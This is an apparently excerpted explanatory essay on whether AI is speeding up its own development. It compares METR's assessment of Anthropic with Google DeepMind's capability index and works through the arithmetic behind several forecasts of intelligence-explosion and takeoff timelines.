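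METR has ties to the companies it studies. It is funded by donations and takes no payment for assessments, but Anthropic let it use Anthropic's models for free. One member of the team discussed a job with Anthropic during this period and declined an offer, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed the member's work. METR also acknowledged that it could lose future access if it criticised redactions. Midway through the project, Anthropic withdrew a planned check of how it divides computing power between safety and capabilities, before METR had reached a conclusion.

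Little suggests that METR was looking for a dramatic result. Mowshowitz notes that its team hadn't expected substantial acceleration and that Greenblatt had predicted a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year. Mowshowitz praises Anthropic for allowing the study but supports the journalist Kelsey Piper's proposal that Congress subpoena the company for the full evidence. His earlier commentary, *Anthropic Risk Report*, credited the company with disclosing alarming information that it could have kept private.

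### Google DeepMind's steady index

In October, Google DeepMind reported "no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI R&D" in its *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). It found that AI was automating some components of the work while people remained involved. "End-to-end" means the whole process of producing a better model. A laboratory can write code or analyse results much faster and still take as long as before to improve its models.

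The news site Decrypt reported in *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (October 2026) that DeepMind's internal index of model capability had risen at a steady rate, even though AI was writing most of the company's production code. Gemini 4 Argon scored above the trend, which DeepMind attributed to more computing power and greater organisational investment rather than to AI doing its research. People had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes.

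The 88% measures how often people are involved in code changes, not how much time AI saves. Suppose every change used to take an engineer ten hours, and AI now handles 12% of changes alone. If engineers still spend ten hours on each of the others, the same staff can make 1.14 times as many changes as before. If they spend only one hour on each, the staff can make about 11 times as many. People are involved in 88% of changes in both cases.

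In an interview a month later, however, Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the laboratory's leaders, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the company's recent gains. The News International reported the interview in *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (November 2026).

His remark may be consistent with the October finding. Under the loosest definition of RSI, AI can be a major cause of progress while the rate stays the same, for example because its help offsets the increasing difficulty of the problems. Gemini releases can also become more frequent without progress accelerating, if each release brings a smaller gain. He may also have been describing models that DeepMind finished after the October report. But if he meant that AI had recently made the capabilities of DeepMind's models grow faster, his view differs from the report's, and DeepMind would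 need new index scores to support his claim.

### Whether both findings can be right

The two studies differ at nearly every step, so their results can't be compared directly.

| | Anthropic, measured by METR | Google DeepMind, measured by its own staff |
|---|---|---|
| Index | AECI | An internal capability index |
| Comparison | October 2025 to October 2026 against March 2024 to October 2025 | New models against the laboratory's own earlier trend |
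| Result | 1.9 times the earlier rate, or 1.1 to 2.9 under other assumptions | A steady rate, with Gemini 4 Argon above the trend |
| Computing power | Faster growth in training compute does not explain the increase | More computing power helps to explain Argon's score |
| AI's part | About 80% of the acceleration | No significant acceleration of the whole process |

Each index combines its own set of benchmarks, and the choice of method affects the result. In METR's results, the same company's acceleration falls from 1.9 to 1.4 when other developers' models are included. If DeepMind's index gave more weight to abilities that AI laboratories find hard to train, it could rise steadily while the AECI sped up. The laboratories could test this explanation by exchanging data and scoring their own models on each other's index.

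Anthropic's and DeepMind's baselines may include different training methods. If nostalgebraist is right, Anthropic's earlier period came before it had the full benefit of reasoning training, and its later period came after. A laboratory that adopted the same methods earlier would already have them in its baseline, so it would show no acceleration in 2026. Anthropic's acceleration and DeepMind's steady rate would then both be real, and neither would be much evidence about self-improvement.

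DeepMind's finding is also consistent with a moderate acceleration. Suppose its index normally rises 15 points a year and each model's score has an error of two or three points, as in Epoch AI's public data. If progress became 1.3 times as fast, a model released six months later would be about 2 points above the old trend, too little to notice. At 1.9 times as fast, it would be almost 7 points above. DeepMind could therefore miss the smaller acceleration, but probably not one as large as METR's central estimate for Anthropic.

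Even considerable help from AI could easily produce only the smaller acceleration. If DeepMind's researchers got the uplift of about 2.8 that Kwa calculated from Anthropic's code volume, and labour and computing power mattered equally to their research, algorithms would improve about 1.7 times as fast. If training compute had been supplying half of all progress and kept growing at its old pace, overall progress would be about 1.3 times as fast.

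At both Anthropic and Google DeepMind, AI writes most of the code and people still direct the most important research. Yet METR found a large acceleration in Anthropic's progress, while DeepMind found none in its own. The share of code that AI writes is therefore a poor guide to whether a laboratory's progress is speeding up. If AI is the main cause of the acceleration at Anthropic, the difference between the laboratories must come from something else, such as stronger internal models or better ways of using them in research.

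The two companies' explanations of their results differ most clearly on computing power. METR could examine Anthropic's training compute and rule out faster compute growth as the cause. DeepMind named extra computing power as one reason for Argon's score, so that score is weak evidence of feedback from AI. DeepMind's other reason, organisational investment, is vaguer. It could mean more staff on the project, but it could also include better internal AI tools, which would be part of the feedback DeepMind was trying to measure.

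DeepMind's position in October resembles Anthropic's in April. At that point, Anthropic had one model well above its trend and attributed the jump to human research. Over the next six months, scores from later internal models made a lasting change look more likely, and METR came to see AI as the main reason for the faster pace. Argon may likewise be the first point on a steeper trend, or the next Gemini models may return to the old trend.

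## How forecasts of take-off depend on the assumed rate

Suppose AI has to improve by as much as it would in ten years at today's pace. At a constant rate, this takes ten years. If the pace doubles at the start and then stays the same, it takes five. If each year's worth of progress takes 20% less time than the one before, the first takes a year, the second almost ten months and the tenth seven weeks, for a total of about 4.5 years.

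| Assumed rate | 10 years of progress | 20 years of progress | 100 years of progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 10 years | 20 years | 100 years |
| One doubling | 5 years | 10 years | 50 years |
| Each year of progress takes 20% less time | 4.5 years | 4.9 years | Just under 5 years |

Assuming that the pace of progress doubles once or that it keeps compounding leads to similar forecasts for ten years' worth of progress, but to forecasts that differ tenfold for a hundred years' worth. A hundred years of progress takes fifty years after a single doubling, whereas any amount fits into five years if the time needed for each further year's worth never stops falling.

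A compounding speed-up is hard to distinguish from a single doubling in early measurements. If each year of progress takes 80% as long as the one before, the fourth takes about six months (0.8³ ≈ 0.51), the same as every year of progress after a single doubling. The next table compares the two cases from that point on.

| Time since the pace doubled | Years of progress if the pace stays doubled | Years of progress if it keeps compounding |
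|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 1 year | 2.0 | 2.2 |
| 18 months | 3.0 | 4.0 |
| 2 years | 4.0 | 6.8 |

On an index that used to rise 15 points a year, the gap after one year is less than four points, and a single model's score can easily be off by two or three. A forecaster who has seen one year of doubled progress therefore has to assume what comes next.

### Forecasts that calculate the rate

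In 2020, Cotra estimated how much effective compute it would take to train human-level AI and projected when developers would have that much. Her median was 2050, according to *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025). Davidson's Full Takeoff Model of 2023 set the target in the same way but let AI speed up progress toward it. The model divides software and hardware research into many tasks. As effective compute grows, AI takes over more of these tasks, which increases research effort and makes software more efficient, raising effective compute further. The growth rate is therefore a result of the model, and an equation of the same family as Jones's determines how fast ideas get harder to find.

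One input to Davidson's model is how much more effective compute it takes to automate all the tasks than to automate 20% of them. Suppose the gap is 10,000-fold and effective compute grows tenfold a year. At that constant rate, AI would cross the gap in four years. If the first tenfold rise took a year and each later one took 20% less time than the one before, AI would cross it in about three.

Eth and Davidson argue that a laboratory that had fully automated its research could soon run orders of magnitude more AI systems as researchers than there are leading human researchers, so progress would jump to a much faster pace. The pace would then keep rising only if λ exceeded β. They think λ probably would exceed β, and that such a laboratory might create dramatically better AI within months, even with fixed computing power.

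In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), Davidson and Tom Houlden estimated a roughly 60% chance that a software intelligence explosion would produce more than three years of progress in less than one year, and a roughly 20% chance that it would produce more than ten. Their estimates depend on the initial jump in the pace of progress, the returns to research, and how far software can improve before it reaches its limits. A large enough jump could meet the three-year threshold by itself, since three years of progress would take nine months if the pace rose fourfold and then stayed constant.

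In a September 2026 paper, Chan and colleagues calculate how long AI progress would take to become ten times faster after full automation. They average estimates from three fields of AI research to get λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01. With these values, each doubling of software efficiency multiplies the growth rate by 2^0.39, or about 1.31, so the next doubling takes 76% as long. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months, progress is more than ten times as fast as today after nine doublings, or about 17 months, and a year's worth of progress at today's pace would then take about five weeks.

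The same shrinking intervals add up to only 19 months for infinitely many doublings, so the equation fails soon after progress reaches the tenfold pace. The forecast also depends on λ itself, not only on its ratio to β. A λ of 1.40 means that doubling the number of researchers makes progress 2.6 times as fast, although duplicated work should keep the gain below twofold. With the same ratio, reaching the tenfold pace takes about 23 months if λ is 1 and about 3.7 years if λ is 0.5.

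The ratio is also uncertain, and in two of the three fields its 90% interval extends below 1. Chan and colleagues leave shortages of computing power and data out of this calculation, and they warn that past growth in computing power may have inflated the estimates. But most of the estimates ignore gains made after a model's main training, so the true ratio could be higher.

The 17 months begin only when AI does all the research. To estimate when research will be automated, Chan and colleagues extrapolate the recent trend in METR's time horizon at a constant rate, and find that by mid-2028 AI could complete research projects of several months. If full automation arrived at the same time, the tenfold pace would follow in late 2029.

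### The AI Futures Project's moving dates

*AI 2027*, a scenario that the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, describes AI going from fully automating coding to superintelligence during 2027. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) estimated in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that progress on the quantitative measures had run at about 65% of the predicted pace. They raised the estimate to about 75% in July. At 65% of the predicted pace, the take-off would last from late 2027 to mid-2029.

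This adjustment lengthens the scenario's timeline but keeps its acceleration. At 65% of the pace, 12 months of progress take about 18, and each step still takes less time than the last. Lifland and Kokotajlo expected further delay because laboratories could not keep increasing training compute and staff so quickly, though AI's help with research would counteract this.

Assuming a faster growth rate can also bring the forecast date forward. Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026), in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, shortened their estimate of the current doubling time for METR's time horizon from 5.5 months to 4 or 4.5. Ten doublings take 55 months at the old rate and 40 or 45 at the new ones. Daniel Kokotajlo's median date for an "Automated Coder", an AI that a company would sooner fire all its human software engineers than stop using, moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. Part of the change came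 because he now thought such an AI would need to complete one-year tasks 80% of the time, rather than three-year tasks, which saves about 1.6 doublings, or six months.

By August, the group had less confidence in the time horizon. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) wrote in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that nobody knows which horizon would amount to automated coding, or whether any finite one would. People also disagree about whether the horizon grows super-exponentially as effective compute rises, so their forecasts differ vastly. The group came to prefer extrapolating the uplift that AI gives software engineers, after subtracting 1 because an uplift of 1 means no help. If the remainder doubles at a steady rate, an uplift of 3 becomes 5, then 9, then 17. The new method made the group's forecast dates only slightly earlier.

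METR's assessment of Anthropic changed the forecasts much more. Lifland and colleagues concluded that AI alone had made progress about 1.7 times as fast, a level that *AI 2027* expected five months later. In August, even their most aggressive forecast had given a speedup that large less than a 4% chance. In November, they all expected a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027 unless developers slowed down on purpose. By their definition, this is roughly an AI that a company would rather use alone than employ the world's best human researchers without AI. They also gave a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would arrive before 2028.

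They forecast the superhuman researcher in several ways, with different assumptions about the rate.

| What Lifland and colleagues extrapolate | Assumed rate | Superhuman AI researcher |
|---|---|---|
| Skill at choosing research directions | The recent pace, with no further acceleration | July or September 2027 |
| Share of Anthropic's research at each level of automation | The recent trend, with no speed-up from automation | Late 2027 |
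| Uplift that staff report | Exponential growth | Mid-2028 |
| Uplift gained with each ECI point | Each point helps by more than the one before | July or December 2027 |
| Their full model, fitted to a 1.7-fold speed-up | Automation keeps raising the pace | February 2027 |

The constant-pace extrapolation in the top row puts the superhuman researcher only five to seven months later than the full model does. Some of that gap comes from the starting point rather than from acceleration, since the full model usually starts from AI with better research judgement. When the milestone is about a year away, the assumed rate changes its date by months. The assumed rate has a much larger effect on forecasts of what happens after AI takes over the research.

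The February date deserves the least confidence. To get it, Lifland and colleagues kept only the simulated futures in which AI had sped up progress as much as METR's estimate implied. Such futures were rare even in the most aggressive version of the model. The model had also just made a badly wrong prediction, and the group couldn't establish why. When they also required a speed-up of 1.2 in May, the forecast date moved later.

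### From a doubled pace to superintelligence within a year

Drawing on METR's assessment, Cotra writes that if the acceleration compounds, "the naive extrapolation implies superintelligence within a year". She considers it a reasonable default that AI will speed up researchers more and more as it improves.

A simple calculation gives a result like hers. Suppose the pace doubled over the past year because AI improved, and the same amount of further improvement would double it again. At twice the speed, that takes six months. The doubling after that takes three months, and all later doublings fit into one more year. If the pace rose s-fold over the past year, the time left is

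1/s + 1/s² + 1/s³ + … = 1/(s − 1) years

The table applies the formula to several estimates for Anthropic.

| Rise in pace over the past year | Where the figure comes from | Time for all further progress |
|---|---|---|
| 1.1-fold | Lowest estimate from METR's alternative assumptions | 10 years |
| 1.4-fold | Estimate that includes other developers' models | 2.5 years |
| 1.7-fold | Speed-up from AI alone | 1.4 years |
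| 1.9-fold | METR's main estimate | 1.1 years |
| 2.9-fold | Highest estimate from METR's alternative assumptions | 6 months |

The same data can thus put the limit six months away or ten years away. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, says more generally that small changes in how fast progress accelerates can make a large difference to when things happen. He put the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50% and worried that some people were overreacting.

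The larger problem is that METR's trend contains no compounding. METR compared two average rates, and a single jump in October 2025 would explain the difference between them. If the pace doubled once and then stayed constant, ten years of progress would take about five, as in the opening example. Even keeping the doubled pace for another year could require uplift to rise ninefold, and a compounding pace would require a larger rise.

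Cotra herself calls the extrapolation naive and makes it conditional on compounding, and she regards her estimate of a tenfold uplift as very uncertain.

Tadepalli (2026), in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, doubts that the uplift is anywhere near ten. He had earlier used a figure of seven in Greenblatt's model of research. He now points out that, on those assumptions, Anthropic should prefer losing 91% of its computing power for experiments to losing its best AI. When OpenAI asked its researchers a similar question, the median answer was to give up 30% of their team's computing power to use the best current models instead of GPT-5.2. Tadepalli calculates that this corresponds to an uplift of about 1.3, which would make overall progress only 1.10 to 1.12 times as fast.

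Tadepalli's comparison understates AI's total contribution, since GPT-5.2 already helped researchers when it came out in December 2025. The answers also come from OpenAI, not Anthropic. He expects the true uplift to be higher than 1.3, though not by much. If he is right, computing power for experiments may explain much of Anthropic's acceleration. In Greenblatt's model, raising this computing power to twice its trend level makes overall progress 1.24 times as fast without any extra help from AI.

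Tadepalli also questions the step from a superhuman AI researcher to superintelligence. AI might master AI research, where it can run tests quickly, and still lack the data to match experts in other fields. METR's assessment doesn't cover this step, so it gives no reason to think the step will be quick.

Davidson's response to METR's findings falls between Cotra's and Tadepalli's. Davidson now expects full automation of AI research considerably sooner, because AI is better at research than he thought and is improving faster. He is only moderately more confident than before that progress will keep accelerating afterwards. He thinks the roughly doubled pace shows that extra research labour helps at least somewhat when computing power is short, but the shortage could still limit progress later. Tadepalli's explanation would weaken even this inference, because if a laboratory also added computing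 power for experiments, its faster pace wouldn't show whether extra labour helps without it.

### Naam's case that the loop is too weak

In September 2026, six weeks before METR published its assessment, the futurist and novelist Ramez Naam argued in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* that no explosion was in sight. Naam (2026) accepts that AI already helps to improve itself, but argues that even fully autonomous self-improvement would not run away, because the loop would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger just to sustain itself.

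Naam argued that although AI is already superhuman in some narrow fields, real research is harder than benchmarks, and impressive scores bring sharply diminishing returns. Because keeping up the pace of progress has taken exponentially more resources, he thought better AI may be necessary just to maintain that pace, as in the steady-state result. He saw no signs of acceleration in the data, and he took OpenAI's figures as further evidence that the feedback from better AI to faster progress was weak.

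He expects AI to improve extremely fast by the standards of nearly any other technology. He notes that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI, says he could be next, and asks for better data.

METR's assessment is evidence against his claim that progress shows no signs of acceleration, at least for Anthropic. It is weaker evidence against his claim about the strength of the loop. Cunningham and colleagues' threshold is about 15% more research effort per ECI point, so a loop 5 to 10 times too weak would add only 1.5–3% per point.

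Even Cotra's tenfold uplift may not be enough to reach the 15% threshold. METR's two trend lines imply that Anthropic's index rose about 39 points between February 2025 and October 2026. Spread evenly over those points, the uplift is about 6% a point. If labour and computing power matter equally, research effort rises by only 3% a point, which is a fifth of the threshold and the top of Naam's range. The comparison is rough because Anthropic's index may not match the ECI point for point. At the lower threshold of about 7%, which assumes faster algorithmic progress, the loop would still be a little over two times too weak. Anthropic's doubled pace therefore doesn't show that the loop can sustain itself yet, because the company's staff and computing power were growing too.

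### Short timelines without acceleration

Someone who accepts Naam's argument can still expect transformative AI soon. Noah Smith, who published Naam's essay on his blog, is undecided about whether an intelligence explosion will happen but writes that the AI of 2040 will "look godlike" either way.

Paul Christiano, head of the Alignment Research Center, made a related argument in *Takeoff speeds* (2018). He expected a "slow" take-off, in which world output doubles over a four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. Doubling in four years requires growth of about 19% a year, several times faster than the world economy has grown in recent decades. Christiano reasoned that developers would build slightly weaker systems before very powerful ones, and that these would already have large effects. He therefore expected the economy to change enormously before superintelligence arrived,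 without a sudden jump from ordinary AI.

Growth still accelerates in Christiano's forecast, with the doubling time falling from four years to one. But progress at a strictly constant rate can also be fast. Kinniment and colleagues measured a doubling time of 3.6 months for the time horizon. If that never changes, the horizon rises from 27 hours to a month of full-time work (about 167 hours) in September 2027, and to a year of work around a year later, at least on tasks with checkable answers.

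Christiano told Patel (2026), in the interview *Paul Christiano*, that the chance of superintelligence within a year is about one in three if developers do not slow down. He expects a rapid intelligence explosion before superintelligence, so this forecast doesn't depend on steady growth. But it shows that someone who argued for a gradual take-off need not expect it to be far away.

How long AI takes to reach a milestone depends on how much progress is needed as well as on the rate of progress. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, Patel (2026) reports that the researcher Ege Erdil gives about a 20% chance of an intelligence explosion before 2029 that makes AI more competent than any human expert, while Kokotajlo gives more than 50%. Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, Patel (2026) expects AI to match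 the best experts in every field by 2030, because he thinks automated research will fit a great deal of progress into one year. If it did not, he would have to forecast a later date or assume that less progress is needed.

### Early observations that would separate the forecasts

Forecasters surveyed in 2025 thought a large acceleration was unlikely. In a pilot survey by METR (2025) and the Forecasting Research Institute, 8 experts on AI forecasting gave a median chance of 20% that the growth rate of effective compute would triple before 2029. Ten "superforecasters", people with an outstanding record on general questions, gave 8%. Tripling meant that effective compute would grow by as large a factor in two years as it had in the six years from the start of 2018 to the start of 2024. Both groups thought that physical computing power was unlikely to build up much faster, and that improvements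 made after a model's main training were the most likely to speed up.

The doubled pace at Anthropic doesn't settle that question, because it covers one company for one year and the survey question covers two years. But METR measured the doubling against 2024 and 2025, when progress was already faster than in most of the survey's baseline period, so it could be closer to the survey's threshold than it seems.

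Respondents to the survey also estimated how new evidence would change their forecasts. If AI outperformed human researchers on open-ended, month-long projects, the superforecasters' median would rise to 18%, while the experts' median would barely change, moving to 20.5%. Better-than-human results on RE-Bench, a set of day-long research tasks, would have little effect on either group's forecasts, since many respondents already expected such results by 2027. The sample was small and unrepresentative, but the responses suggest that month-long projects are a more useful test than another record on a benchmark of short tasks.

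Scores for new models could show within months which forecasts are more accurate. The table starts in October 2026 and uses the compounding calculation from Cotra's case, on the assumption that Anthropic's index used to rise 15 points a year and had reached twice that pace.

| Time after October 2026 | Gain if the old pace returns | Gain if the doubled pace holds | Gain if the pace compounds |
|---|---|---|---|
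| 3 months | 4 points | 8 points | 9 points |
| 6 months | 8 points | 15 points | 21 points |
| 9 months | 11 points | 23 points | 42 points |

In January 2027, a compounding pace would still look like a doubled one. By April, the difference would be larger than the usual error in a model's score, although one unusual model could still be misleading, as Mythos Preview might have been. By July, the forecasts would be easy to tell apart, provided the index still included enough tasks that are too hard for the best models.

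Even a gain of 21 points would support self-sustaining acceleration only if computing power for experiments and staff numbers had stayed on trend. Anthropic could also check the size of the uplift by asking its own researchers OpenAI's question, with the choice being between giving up some of their computing power for experiments and working with no AI at all. Under Tadepalli's assumptions, a researcher with a true uplift of ten should be willing to give up about 94% of that computing power before giving up AI, so a typical answer of 30% would mean that the uplift is far below ten.

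Comparing laboratories is another way to check whether AI's help with research drives progress. Tadepalli notes that Google DeepMind's newest models have closed much of the public gap to OpenAI and Anthropic, although its reported gains from research automation look smaller than Anthropic's. If DeepMind keeps pace without similar gains, AI's help with research probably does not determine the speed of progress at the frontier. The case for feedback gets stronger if DeepMind's own index starts rising faster as its researchers rely more on AI.

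If a superhuman AI researcher arrives in late 2027, that would not show that progress had accelerated, because Lifland and colleagues get similar dates from the recent pace alone. If none exists by the end of 2028, that would count against both the forecasts that assume acceleration and those that assume a constant rate. The clearest test of the forecasts that assume acceleration comes after full automation. If Chan and colleagues are right about the rate, the first three doublings of software efficiency will take about 4.5, 3.4 and 2.6 months, whereas at a constant rate each would take about 4.5 months.
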